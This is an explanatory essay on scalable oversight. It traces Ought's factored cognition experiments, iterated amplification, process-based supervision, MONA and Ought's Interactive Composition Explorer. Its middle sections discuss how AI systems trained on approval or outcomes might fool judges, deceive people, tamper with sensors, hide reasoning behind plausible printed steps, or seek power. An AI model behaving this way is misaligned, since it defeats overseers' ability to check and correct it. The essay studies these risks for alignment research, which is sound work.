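# Replacing recorded human decomposition traces with model-generated ones

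## What is a decomposition trace, and how far did recording human ones get?

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work no single person can fully check. Training a model requires a signal of how well it is doing, which a computer program can supply for Go and a person can supply for labelling photographs. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) gave designing a public transit system as a task where neither can supply the signal. One person cannot weigh every route, cost and risk, and the results take about ten years to arrive. Developers tend to use an easier measure instead, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a model that optimises hard for that may learn to manipulate the users.

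One proposed remedy is to split the work into steps small enough for one person to take or check. Ought, a nonprofit, tested this proposal with people in 2018 and 2019. Its June 2019 talk, *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, uses the example of choosing between laser eye surgery and glasses. A patient without medical training cannot tell who is right when one expert recommends the surgery and another advises against it. But she can read the ten most relevant Reddit posts and check an answer about which factors they discuss. With that answer and a similar one about the latest clinical trial, she can judge the harder question of which factors to consider. She can then compare surgery and glasses on each factor.

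A decomposition trace records the question, the subquestions, their answers and the final answer for one problem broken up in this way. A worker is the person or model that takes a single step. The question in the following trace comes from a set of estimation problems that Ought compiled in 2019, and the answers are round figures for illustration.

| Part of the trace | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | How many cells are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis* frog? |
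| Subquestion 1 | What is the volume of an adult frog of this species? |
| Answer 1 | About 100 cubic millimetres |
| Subquestion 2 | What is the volume of one of its cells? |
| Answer 2 | About one millionth of a cubic millimetre |
| Final answer | The first volume divided by the second: about 100 million |

Developers can use such steps in three ways that are easy to confuse. They can have a model write and answer subquestions when somebody asks it something, without training it on any traces. They can also train a model on steps that people wrote, or on steps that it or another model wrote. In 2018 researchers planned to have people write the steps, partly because they expected a system that imitates reasoning people endorse to be easier to trust.

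### The plan to record people

A program can learn from the complete records of Go players' games, but people who think through a question leave no comparable record because most of their thinking happens in their heads. Ought's project overview, *Factored Cognition*, describes recording people's explicit actions in narrow contexts as the "only concrete way we know" to turn thinking into training data.

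Ought described the design in a May 2018 talk. Each person works in a workspace that shows one question, where they can reply, write notes on a scratchpad or ask subquestions. Each subquestion opens a new workspace for someone else, who sees that question but not the wider problem, and who can ask further subquestions. Each workspace has a budget that limits how far the tree of subquestions can grow. People have about 15 minutes per workspace, which is too short to build up an understanding of the problem that the record would miss. Workers pass long texts as pointers that can be opened when needed, so someone can ask why a character in a novel crashed a car without pasting the novel into the question.

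Ought treated the person in the workspace as a function, the human policy, which maps a context (everything the workspace contains at that moment) to an action. The function has no memory, so anything missing from the context cannot affect the action. After each action, a fixed rule called the transition function produces new contexts. When the worker on the frog question asks for the animal's volume, the rule opens a workspace for that subquestion and adds a reference to it in the original one. A recorded session is a list of contexts, each paired with the action a person took, which is the form of data that supervised learning requires. In the top workspace of the frog example, the worker asks two subquestions and then divides the results, which gives three pairs.

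Automation would start by repeating the earlier action whenever a context had come up before. The harder stage was to have a model imitate people in new contexts and abstain where it could not predict well what a person would do. Ought worried about false confidence because mistakes accumulate over a sequence of steps. If a model gets 99 per cent of steps right and its errors are independent, it will complete a 100-step trace without error only about 37 per cent of the time.

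Even a perfect imitator of single steps would be too slow for large problems. The project overview describes a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself. If every copy can also call on 100 copies, the next level of the tree has 10,000 workers and the one below it a million. Researchers use the term "amplification" for this kind of delegation, in which a worker answers a question by passing subquestions to copies of a model (or, in the thought experiment, of a person). To reduce the computation required, they add distillation, training one model to reproduce the slow composite system's answers. The distilled model then serves as the assistant in the next round of amplification.

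Ought explained in later notes on the talk that distillation teaches a network only the tree's answers to questions. The network could not learn all the individual steps, because the full tree is too large for anyone to write out. People's traces therefore had the fairly narrow purpose in this plan of teaching a model how one worker behaves in one workspace.

### The 2018 experiment on iterated amplification

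Christiano and colleagues built a working version of the scheme at OpenAI. It involves an expert H, who knows how to break questions up, and an agent X, a neural network that starts out giving random answers. Consulting H for every training example would cost too much, so the researchers added a human predictor, H′, a model that learns to imitate H and then generates further training data in H's place. Four processes run at the same time:

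1. The system draws a question Q, and H answers it with help from X. H asks a subquestion Q₁, X returns an answer A₁, and the two repeat this k times before H gives a final answer A. The system stores the transcript τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
2. H′ trains on the stored transcripts to predict H's decisions, that is, each subquestion Qᵢ and the final answer A.
3. The system draws many more questions, and H′ answers them in H's place, again with X's help. The system keeps only the pairs (Q, A).
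4. X trains on those pairs by ordinary supervised learning.

The transcript in the first process is a decomposition trace one level deep. It contains X's answer to each subquestion but not how X arrived at it. H′ is trained on whole transcripts, while X is trained only on questions and final answers. Recording has to continue throughout training, because X's answers change as it improves and H′ needs new transcripts of H responding to them.

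One of the test tasks shows how X can improve without anybody supplying correct answers to the hard questions. Given a permutation σ of 64 elements, X must find where an element ends up after many applications of σ. To find σ⁸(5), H uses the identity σ⁸(5) = σ⁴(σ⁴(5)). It first asks X where 5 lands after four applications. If X answers 12, H asks where 12 lands after four more, and if X answers 31, H gives 31 as its answer. X's answers are useless at first, but H can work out two or three applications alone by looking up single applications of σ, and X learns to copy those results. Once X has learned them, H can use X's answers to work out four to seven applications, X learns those too, and so on.

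The researchers ran the scheme on five tasks of this sort and counted how often it consulted H.

| Task | What X had to answer | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable defined through a chain of others | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | The place of an element after up to 64 applications | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs matching a pattern | 10,000 |
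| Union find | The label of the tree that contains a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a directed graph | 24,000 |

Ordinary supervised learning on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples for the same tasks, several hundred times more than even the 24,000 queries for shortest path. X learned almost as fast under amplification as it did from correct answers, although amplification took about twice the computation per question. Christiano and colleagues expected amplification to need fewer examples on realistic tasks too, reasoning that breaking up a problem with X's help is strictly easier than solving it without that help.

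A hand-coded algorithm played the human in all five tasks, so no person wrote any of these steps. The researchers said their results did not show whether people can decompose interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions that people would produce. An algorithm is easy to predict because it follows a short set of rules and makes no errors from fatigue or misreading. The 6,000 to 24,000 queries are therefore how many it took to learn tidy rules for toy problems. The researchers expected realistic tasks to require many more, and thought that imitating H might take a high-quality language model.

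### What happened when people took the steps

Ought's experiments addressed the part that the algorithm had left open. Ought (2018) reported in July that it had so far run only informal sessions in which a single user did all the steps. In a side project on predicting human judgments, participants estimated the probability that statements about politics and numerical quantities were true, several times over and with more time at each attempt. The researchers tried to predict the slow judgments from the fast ones, but flaws in the dataset made it hard to use for this purpose. Two researchers who attempted the predictions by hand did about as well as simple statistical models. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's head, spent about 400 hours on the project, which the team judged to have brought "relatively little scientific gain".

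Ought began experiments with several people late in 2018. It held seven one-hour online sessions with its question-answering app Mosaic, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and similar organisations, for a total of about 50 participant-hours. In most sessions the group answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, usually with 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours, and the groups finished only a few of those they attempted. Stuhlmüller later explained that Ought had deliberately kept its experiments small and recruited people who already knew the research, because it could easily do busywork at a larger scale and learn nothing.

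A looser format did not do better. In an app called Relay, each participant worked on a programming puzzle for ten minutes and then passed notes to the next, but did not have to ask subquestions. Participants solved four of 40 problems in 281 attempts, which took about 47 hours in total. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either, so Ought could not tell how much of the failure came from splitting the work. At the end of the year, Ought concluded that factored cognition, its name for this way of thinking in small separate pieces, seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

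Recording people worked very well in one formal case. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, worked through the evaluation of two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, and the software stored his actions. It could then evaluate every later expression without him by repeating those actions. This worked because the same few situations keep recurring in lambda calculus evaluation. Questions about a passage of English prose are much less repetitive, so a model would have to generalise from the recorded steps.

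In March 2019 Ought switched from factored generation, in which participants produce answers by decomposition, to factored evaluation, in which they break up the task of judging answers that somebody else has produced. Ought gave four reasons in its October 2019 update. First, where experts or machine learning systems can already produce good answers and people can evaluate them, it saw no point in rebuilding that ability from small steps. Second, evaluating an answer is often easier than producing one, just as checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving it. Third, its experiments had shown that factored generation needs extremely large trees for any task of interesting complexity. Fourth, the available shortcuts were to let experts answer whole branches and to let adversaries choose which branches to examine, which already made the set-up close to evaluation.

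The remaining reason concerns training a model to imitate recorded steps. A demonstration shows what to do, but a model that cannot copy it exactly must also learn which deviations matter. Suppose the recorded step is a question about the volume of the frog. If one model generates a question about how much space the frog takes up and another generates one about its colour, both differ from the record, but only the second is wrong. The record alone does not show this difference. Judgments of better and worse do, and a developer can turn them into a reward for reinforcement learning.

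None of these reasons was that better language models could write the decompositions. Ought wanted to use systems trained end to end, but it wrote in the same update that it still relied mainly on human participants because machine learning was not yet advanced enough for open-ended reasoning.

By October 2019 Ought had more than 60 participants, who together worked over 150 hours a week. In the new format, a judge decided what a critic thought of a music album while reading no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest and the other tried to pass off a wrong answer, but neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each went to a new judge, who chose between two expert answers in the same way.

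Trees grew too large here as well. In an example that Ought called extreme, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for more than two months, and the tree still had no answer at the top. Ought could not tell from an unfinished tree whether a strategy picks the right answer, so it introduced a rule under which the two experts agree to explore a single branch and concede the rest. It had also hoped that participants would discover good ways to decompose questions by playing to win. They mostly found tricks that suited the rules of the game, and Ought decided to have its own staff devise the strategies. Even skilled participants made avoidable mistakes, so Ought considered giving each subtask to several people and taking a vote.

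A follow-up experiment measured how much people differ in judging the same small step. Ought (2020) had experts write short structured arguments for true and false claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews, and showed each judge one step of an argument without the review. An argument passed only if every step passed. Across 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones, but this was after Ought had tuned the settings for the best result. With a different way of combining the judgments, 40 per cent of the accepted claims were false. The results were fragile because judges disagreed widely about whether the same step was valid.

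That disagreement also matters for imitation, although these judges evaluated steps rather than writing them. The 2018 design treated all workers as one human policy, a simplification that Stuhlmüller called obviously false in the talk. If two people do different things when shown the same context, a model trained on both has no single correct action to learn.

### Training GPT-2 on decompositions

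Alongside its work with people, Ought tested how soon a model could take over writing subquestions. It fine-tuned GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on two narrow kinds of problem.

The first used Complex Web Questions, a dataset of questions that combine several facts, such as which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last. GPT-2 broke each question into subquestions, and the system sent those to Google and combined the results into an answer. About 30 per cent of the answers were correct. For the numerical estimation problems, including the one about the frog, Ought trained GPT-2 on human demonstrations and found that the model could learn from them only if people wrote them in a rigid format, with a formal restatement of the question, the quantities to look up, and a formula such as A1 / A2 for combining them. In that format, the model's predictions matched the human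 steps 15 per cent of the time on problems held back from training.

The 30 per cent is the share of final answers that were correct, which a poor or lucky search result can affect as much as the quality of the subquestions. The 15 per cent is the share of steps that matched a person's, so it may exclude sensible decompositions that the person did not choose. Neither figure is the share of steps that were good. Ought called the results initial and weak evidence that fine-tuning general language models on decomposition might be promising, which seems fair.

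Ought also wanted to know how many human traces full automation would require. Hestness and colleagues had found in 2017 that the error on new examples falls as a power law of the amount of data in several areas of machine learning. If the error is proportional to D⁻ᵇ, where D is the size of the dataset, then halving the error takes k = 2^(1/b) times as much data, whatever the size of the dataset. Whether a recording programme is affordable therefore depends on k. With k = 3, cutting the error to an eighth takes 27 times the data, and with k = 10 it takes 1,000 times. Ought reproduced the power law on small decomposition tasks and used early estimates of k to choose the rigid format for its numerical problems. It described the exercise as a first step and published neither the values of k nor an estimate of the total number of traces, so the question of cost raised by the experiment with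 the hand-coded algorithm remained unanswered for human traces.

Ought finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters and later a research assistant. In a public Q&A in 2022, Ought said the experiments had been hard to learn from because, when one failed, the team often could not tell whether it had chosen an unsuitable task or whether decomposition itself did not solve the problem.

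Others tried to train models on recorded human steps, though not on trees of subquestions. OpenAI started WebGPT (2021) from demonstrations of people searching the web and quoting pages to answer questions, then improved its answers with a second model trained on people's preferences. In the Visible Thoughts Project, MIRI (2021) sought transcripts of text adventures annotated with the thoughts a human author would have while writing them. MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) lists a reward of $200,000 for the dataset and a further $1,000,000 for one ten times larger. MIRI announced in its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it was shutting the project down.

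## What was human authorship of the steps supposed to guarantee?

In 2018 researchers recorded people partly because no model could yet break up open-ended questions well. They also expected this to improve safety, and their arguments for the safety benefit combine several claims that could be true or false independently. The list below separates those claims, though no author sets them out in this form.

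1. Endorsement: each step is one that people approve of.
2. Human objective: the person determines what counts as a good answer, because no external reward defines it.
3. Isolation: no hidden state builds up from one step to the next.
4. No selection by result: nobody keeps traces, or trains a model to produce them, because they reach a rewarded result.
5. Outside origin: the data does not come from the model in training or a close relative of it.

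### Endorsement

In Ought's May 2018 talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller contrasted training a system only to succeed at a task with also supervising its reasoning. Success shows only indirectly what a system is trying to do. If the system can act only through steps that people endorse, any bad outcome has to come from a sequence of endorsed steps. Stuhlmüller called this "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour, but a much better starting point. The frog example shows one reason for his caution. A worker who sees only two volumes will correctly divide one by the other, even if a colleague looked up the wrong species.

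Endorsing a step is also different from writing it, since someone can endorse a step a model wrote or reject one she wrote herself when she was tired. Ought's stated objective was the action people would endorse after deliberation, which a recorded action only approximated. It did not want to capture everyday reasoning, and it expected that making people think in small explicit steps would change how they thought.

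Ought's January 2020 experiment with arguments about film reviews bears directly on how reliably people can tell a good step from a bad one. Experts argued for claims that they thought were either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false, such as the claim that a film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. A second expert added quotations to rebut each argument. For comparison, Ought also had judges assess the claim alone, the claim with quotations, or single steps of a longer version of the argument. In the longer version, quotations supported subclaims, and the subclaims supported the claim. It had 4.2 steps on average, and at least four judges estimated how likely each step's conclusion was to be true.

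Ought used two settings to combine the judges' estimates and decide whether a step passed. The first was a percentile, which determined how much weight the sceptical judges had. For example, if four judges answer 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent. The second was a threshold that the combined figure had to reach for the step to pass. For each version, Ought chose the settings that accepted the largest number of true claims while keeping more than 80 per cent of accepted claims true.

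| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of the longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The arguments helped, since judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. But the results do not show whether splitting an argument into more steps worked better than showing the quotations directly, and some judges of the longer version saw slightly more text. The best setting for the longer version used the first percentile, so in practice the most sceptical judge decided each step. Averaging would have let more false claims through, because judges tended to believe what they read. Their mean estimate was above 50 per cent for most steps, including steps whose conclusions the experts considered false.

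Requiring every step to pass can also reject sound arguments when judges make mistakes. If judges accept a sound step 85 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, an argument with four sound steps passes only about half the time.

Some errors occurred because each judge saw only a little of the text. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists, supported by quotations that called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was spread through the review and did not fit into a 200-character rebuttal. Ought examined nine false claims that passed in a more typical setting and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight. It also examined twelve true claims that failed and found that mistakes by the experts who wrote the arguments had contributed substantially to eight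 of the failures.

These were Ought's own employees, who knew the purpose of the experiment and chose the claims they would argue for. Ought thought unclear instructions might explain part of the disagreement, and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. The figures therefore apply to short arguments about prose and may be too pessimistic for subjects with clear rules. They still count against treating human authorship as a sign of quality, because people wrote every step of the arguments for false claims, and many of those steps looked acceptable to other people.

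### The human objective

Christiano and colleagues gave a different reason for involving a person. They compared iterated amplification with expert iteration, the method behind the game-playing program AlphaZero, in which a network learns from a search procedure that finds better moves than the network would choose alone. In a game, the rules determine who has won. Iterated amplification has no equivalent, so the standard for a good answer comes only from how the person chooses subquestions and combines the replies. In the public transit example, someone has to decide how much a longer walk for elderly passengers matters compared with a lower fare. The model is supposed to learn that judgment along with the facts.

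The 2018 experiments could not test this argument, because an algorithm took the person's place and every task had a correct answer. The argument also does not require a person to write every step. Christiano and colleagues expected that a very sophisticated model might take over even identifying useful subquestions. A person could still set the objective by deciding what to do with the replies, although a model that chooses all the subquestions also influences which considerations the person sees.

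Stuhlmüller pointed out that Ought's objective was circular, because Ought wanted to automate deliberation and defined the right action as the one people would endorse after deliberation. He thought this might be useful, since better deliberation could keep the training signal ahead of the system being trained. The circularity also means that an early error in judgment could affect the standard developers use later. In areas such as arithmetic, where a program can check the answer, developers do not need a person to provide that standard.

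### Isolation

Workers in Ought's design exchange only written messages, so a plan or a misunderstanding cannot build up unseen over many steps. This assurance depends on how the workspaces are arranged, not on having people in them. A system that makes a fresh model call for each subquestion and supplies only that workspace's text has the same property.

Model calls can be easier to isolate than people, who remember what they have seen. In the 2020 experiment, Ought had too few participants to avoid giving some of them several steps of the same argument. It asked them whether they had picked up information from elsewhere in the argument and excluded their judgments if they had. A new model call contains no information from earlier calls unless the developer includes it.

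A chain of thought, where a model writes its reasoning as one continuous text, does not have this property. The model computes each new word from all the preceding text, reusing its internal computations on that text, so a reader cannot isolate the information that a given step used, even if the steps are numbered.

Even where isolation holds, it restricts only what passes between workspaces, so the thinking inside each one goes unobserved, whether a person or a model does it. Long messages also let more information through. Ought thought short messages would be easier to automate and would protect against some security problems, although it expected workers to need somewhat more than the one or two sentences in its examples. Copies of one model share the same training, so they can make the same mistake in separate workspaces without exchanging messages.

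### No selection by result

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, made the clearest case for training models by imitation rather than reward. If a model imitates an amplified person perfectly, and the process repeats, the result behaves like an enormous tree of people consulting one another, known as HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). All the optimisation in the tree (the search for answers that achieve something) comes from people whom the developers choose and instruct.

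Hubinger contrasted training a model to imitate a person with training it to maximise a person's approval of its answers. Training for approval can reward the model for fooling the person with answers that look better than they are, which imitation does not. But people may recognise good ideas that they would never have produced, and a rating may give a richer training signal than the distance from a demonstration. Hubinger thought training for approval could make the system more or less capable, depending on how many of the convincing ideas turned out to be bad.

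Imitation would produce HCH only with unlimited data, model capacity and training time, so any real system would fall short in ways that are hard to predict. People also respond to rewards. Participants in Ought's 2019 games found tricks that worked under the rules, and a model trained on their recorded moves would have learned those tricks.

The researchers did not expect to rely on imitation alone. In later notes on the talk, Stuhlmüller wrote that imitation is easier to explain but that competitive systems would probably need reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications they would learn a reward from the amplified system and train the agent to maximise it. Hubinger considered training a model both to imitate the amplified system and to earn reward when its answers help a person succeed at some task. Developers could reduce the weight on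 the reward towards zero, and the system would then approach HCH. But while the reward applies, it trains the model to change what a person does, and deceiving the person is one way to do that.

### Outside origin

None of these authors presented the origin of the data as a separate safeguard. The closest argument is Stuhlmüller's hope that AI systems would "inherit our epistemic situation", for example by being as uncertain as people are about the right decision theory. Traces written by people could pass on that uncertainty, but a model that learns from its own traces has no new source for it.

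The 2018 method never fully met this condition, however, because the agent helped produce both the expert's transcripts and the answers it trained on. Hubinger allowed for even less human input, noting that a model could replace the person a fixed fraction of the time, or whenever it was confident, with effectively the same result. Ought similarly expected people's decompositions to work as algorithms that a system could apply to large external datasets to generate the subquestions and answers for training.

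The expert's new transcripts brought in decisions from outside the system throughout training. If a model makes those decisions too, there is no longer an independent response to errors that the agent and the predictor share.

### What the trained agent inherited

All five properties describe the traces, and a distilled agent need not follow the traces it learned from. Christiano and colleagues wrote that training discards the hierarchical decomposition and that the agent's procedure will generally not mirror it. The agent may learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. They considered this flexibility important because solving the parts of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than solving them together.

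Human steps were therefore a reason to trust the answers in the training data, but gave no direct assurance about the steps inside the agent. Stuhlmüller's later notes separate three ideas that he thought his talk had mixed up. The first is an agent that acts in a visible workspace by steps an expert would approve. The second is distillation, which copies only the answers of a large tree of experts. The third is transparency, which means checking whether the distilled agent faithfully reproduces the behaviour it was meant to copy, perhaps by examining the inside of the network. There was never any assurance about a distilled agent's internal steps, so replacing human authors with a model removes none. The change matters more for a system that still works through visible steps when people use it.

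### From writing the steps to supervising them

By 2022 Ought was arguing for visible steps without insisting that people write them. In Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun described a spectrum of machine learning systems. At one end, developers build a system from a task decomposition that people understand, then supervise the reasoning steps directly. At the other, they optimise the whole system on its final results.

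Having separate parts does not make a system process-based. MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi without human games, has one network that appears to model how the game develops. But its developers trained all its networks together to maximise reward, so this network need not represent the game in a way anyone can interpret. In Stuhlmüller and Byun's example of a good process, a literature review on iron supplements, the reviewer clarifies the question, searches for papers, checks each study's population and risk of bias, discards those that fail and summarises the rest. Each task has a purpose that a person can understand and check before anyone knows whether the supplements worked.

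They gave two reasons for supervising the process. It could make AI useful for decisions whose results take decades to appear, such as long-term policy, where there is little outcome data to train on. It also avoids rewarding a system for a measure that it can manipulate. For a capable system trained on outcomes, tampering with the sensors might be easier than achieving the outcome they are supposed to measure.

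Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted "human (or human-like)" demonstrations and feedback for the subtasks. They also proposed that the system could break up a task as it goes, since decomposition is another subtask. Their argument therefore depends mainly on the steps being endorsed and not being selected by their results, and a model can write the steps as long as the supervision works.

Stuhlmüller and Byun expected most systems in practice to fall somewhere between purely process-based and purely outcome-based. A question-answering system could use separate models to write search queries, extract passages and summarise them, each trained on human demonstrations or feedback. WebGPT instead learned query strategies that led to highly rated final answers. Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that end-to-end training can almost always improve any single measure, and that the parts may then lose their separate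 meanings. They hoped that an advanced process-based system would reject such changes to itself. A commenter on the post doubted that its maintainers would ask it to reject them, given the pressure to improve results. Another replied that maintainers also have reason to be cautious, because a system optimised only for results may behave unexpectedly in new conditions.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) applied step-by-step feedback to a model's own mathematical solutions. It rewarded each correct step instead of only the correct final answer, and described the result as a chain of thought "endorsed by humans". People endorse steps that the model writes, so Hubinger's concern about approval applies. The model benefits from any step that the judge wrongly considers correct.

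### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, questioned whether model-generated steps amount to a process at all. Suppose someone asks an AI to design a cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distances. The AI thinks, prints a proposed step, thinks again and prints the next one. Each printed step is the outcome of thinking that nobody sees, even though the sequence looks like a process people can follow, so Byrnes described calling the steps a process as "almost a shell game". Developers may hope that the printed steps contain all the reasoning that matters, and he wanted a plan that would make this true.

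A person's thinking within a workspace is hidden too, but Ought limited it to about 15 minutes, and readers could assume it was ordinary human thought. They can't assume that about a model's hidden thinking, especially if the model was trained with rewards for traces that score well.

Stuhlmüller and Byun partly answered this in their original post. They wanted to limit how much computation happens in each opaque part and how much uninterpretable information passes between parts, so that a model would have little room to hide extensive knowledge. Byrnes was open to the idea that a small enough step leaves no room for a dangerous plan, but he doubted that a system restricted in this way could do much useful work.

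He evaluated a different version of the proposal in detail, one he learned from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It allows the AI hours of hidden thinking, as long as it has no access to the outside world during that time. Auditors sometimes examine a proposed action before anyone carries it out, and their verdict is used to train only the thinking that led to that proposal. The consequences of real actions are never used as a reward. Researchers now also call this approach MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

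Byrnes agreed that Karnofsky's version solves one problem with ordinary training on outcomes, which rewards an AI for gaining influence through a small manipulation if this helps it finish a task. Karnofsky's version may still teach the AI to make proposals look better than they are, but Byrnes accepted that this is much less dangerous than teaching it to seek power.

Two objections remained. The first was that an AI could acquire long-term goals of its own, because predicting what an auditor will approve requires expectations about the future, and those goals might matter only once the AI was in an unfamiliar situation. Karnofsky replied that this seemed noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding unintended outcomes. The second objection, which Byrnes felt more strongly about, was the loss of capability. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier at what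 temperature it tempers its steel. The auditor would need to know a great deal about the design to tell that this is the right question and not one of a thousand similar ones. Byrnes assumed that advanced AI would learn mainly through a particular form of reinforcement learning, and warned that his conclusions might not apply to language models.

### Four roles for a person

The disagreement is easier to follow if we separate the four roles that "human supervision" can refer to. People filled all four in Ought's 2020 experiment.

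| Role | What the person does | Who did it in the 2020 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the decomposition | Decides what form the steps take and what each worker sees | The researchers who set the format of claims, subclaims and quotations |
| Producing the steps | Writes the subquestions, answers or arguments | The experts who wrote the arguments and chose the rebuttals |
| Judging the steps | Decides whether a step is acceptable | The participants who saw one step at a time |
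| Supplying the correct answers | States what the final answer should be | The experts who had read the whole review |

A person can design a decomposition without carrying it out. Ought later used "recipe" to mean a program that describes how to break down a task, and a model can do the work the recipe assigns. The designer controls isolation, because the recipe determines what each call can see.

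The 2018 plan had people write the steps, and only this role makes the steps themselves human in origin. It also avoids selection by result, as long as nobody rewards the writers for reaching a particular answer or discards the traces that miss it. Judging lets people express what they value in an answer and provides endorsement to the extent that the judges are reliable. However, a model trained on their judgments may learn to satisfy the judges.

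When people supply only the correct answers, nobody checks the steps. If a person tells a model only that the frog has about 100 million cells, the model could reach that number by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell, whether both volumes are correct or both are ten times too large.

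## How did Ought's Interactive Composition Explorer put a model in the worker's place?

The 2018 plan needed recordings of people to teach a model how a worker behaves. By 2022, a general language model could attempt a step from written instructions alone. That October, Ought released the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), software that relies on this ability. Ought hoped other researchers would help it develop process-based supervision.

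ICE is a Python library for writing recipes that send each subtask to an agent, ICE's term for a worker. It records each call's inputs and outputs, which the developer can later browse as a tree.

According to the documentation for Ought's *Interactive Composition Explorer* (ICE), a recipe is a set of steps that would produce a good overall answer if someone carried them out and did a good job in each workspace in isolation. A recipe can meet this standard even if no person ever runs it. But the standard assumes that every step goes well, and ICE's agents generally attempt every subtask they receive, "however badly". In Ought's more cautious 2018 design, the model was supposed to abstain when it could not predict what a person would do.

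### Changing the worker with one setting

Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022), in *Factored Cognition Primer*, taught readers to write recipes, starting with one that simply passes on a question. The same recipe runs in three modes:

| Mode | Who answers each call |
|---|---|
| `human` | A person typing at the command line |
| `augmented` | A person who sees the model's answer as a default |
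| `machine` | A model, usually GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model |

The command `python qa_simple.py --mode human` puts a person in the workspace. Without `--mode human`, a model takes every step, because machine mode is the default. Developers can also choose a particular agent for one type of subtask, such as classification.

In machine mode, ICE uses GPT-3, which learned from a huge amount of text that people wrote, but not from recordings of people breaking up these questions in human mode. Running a recipe does not change the model. ICE therefore skips the stage in which a human predictor learns from transcripts. It also leaves out distillation, so running a recipe repeatedly does not reduce the number of model calls it needs.

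Isolation survives the change of worker, since ICE's agents keep no information between calls, with the exception, as Stuhlmüller and colleagues noted, of humans.

### One question at depth one

The amplification chapter of the Primer comes closest to the 2018 scheme, because the model writes the subquestions as well as answering them. Its recipe takes a question and a depth, which limits how many layers of subquestions the tree can have:

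1. At depth 0, the program sends the question to the model and returns the answer.
2. At any greater depth, it first has the model write two to five subquestions that would help. The prompt requires questions that "stand alone", so that a worker can answer them without seeing the original.
3. The program runs this whole procedure on each subquestion, with the depth reduced by one.
4. It then puts the subquestions and their answers into a new prompt as background information, adds the original question, and has the model answer it using the background where helpful.

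The prompt for subquestions tells the model what kind of subquestions to write but includes no worked examples of a decomposition.

If the model always writes b subquestions, a run to depth d takes T(d) = 2 + b × T(d − 1) calls, where T(0) = 1. The 2 stands for the call that writes the subquestions and the call that gives the final answer. With five subquestions, depth 1 takes 7 calls, depth 2 takes 37 and depth 3 takes 187. ICE can run independent calls in parallel, which saves time but not computation.

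Stuhlmüller and colleagues used the question "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?" At depth 0, GPT-3 answered that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. For depth 1 it wrote five subquestions, whose answers appear here in shortened form:

| Subquestion | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is creatine? | An organic acid that helps supply energy to cells, mainly in muscles |
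| What is cognition? | The mental process of acquiring knowledge and understanding |
| How does creatine affect cognition? | The evidence is mixed: some studies found better memory and reaction time, others no significant effect |
| What are the benefits of creatine on cognition? | It improves cognitive function in healthy adults and in people with certain conditions, such as Parkinson's disease |
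| What are the side effects of creatine on cognition? | The research is inconclusive: some studies suggest an improvement, others no significant effect |

With answers like these as background, the final call produced a more cautious reply: some studies found improvements in memory and reaction time, others found no significant effects, and the effect might vary between individuals. At depth 2, the reply was that the evidence was inconclusive and more research was needed.

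The depth 1 answer sounds better, but the trace gives little reason to think the decomposition was responsible. The subquestion "How does creatine affect cognition?" rewords the original question, and the final answer closely follows the reply to it, so rewording alone might have been enough. The subquestion about side effects got an answer about benefits, and the confident claim about healthy adults conflicts with the mixed evidence in the row above it. The program never looked anything up, so all of these statements about studies came from GPT-3's training. The Primer presents the example as a demonstration of the code and does not measure whether greater depth makes answers more accurate.

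The recipe also writes all its subquestions before it has any answers, so it cannot follow the strategy from the 2018 permutation task, where the expert's second question depended on the answer to the first. Stuhlmüller and colleagues left readers the exercise of writing a version that chooses each subquestion based on earlier answers. Another exercise is to show the model the questions higher up the tree. This might make the answers more relevant, but each worker would then see the wider problem, which Ought's original workspaces hid.

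The Primer also tries GPT-3 as a judge of answers. One test uses a school mathematics problem in which 16 people share 96 cookies equally. When the prompt contained only the answer, 6 cookies each, the model gave it a 7 per cent probability of being correct. Adding the full, correct working raised the probability to 32 per cent, so the model still rated the right answer as probably wrong. One problem is not enough to assess the model's general reliability, but it shows that a model that can carry out a step can't necessarily judge whether a step is correct.

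### Improving recipes against known answers

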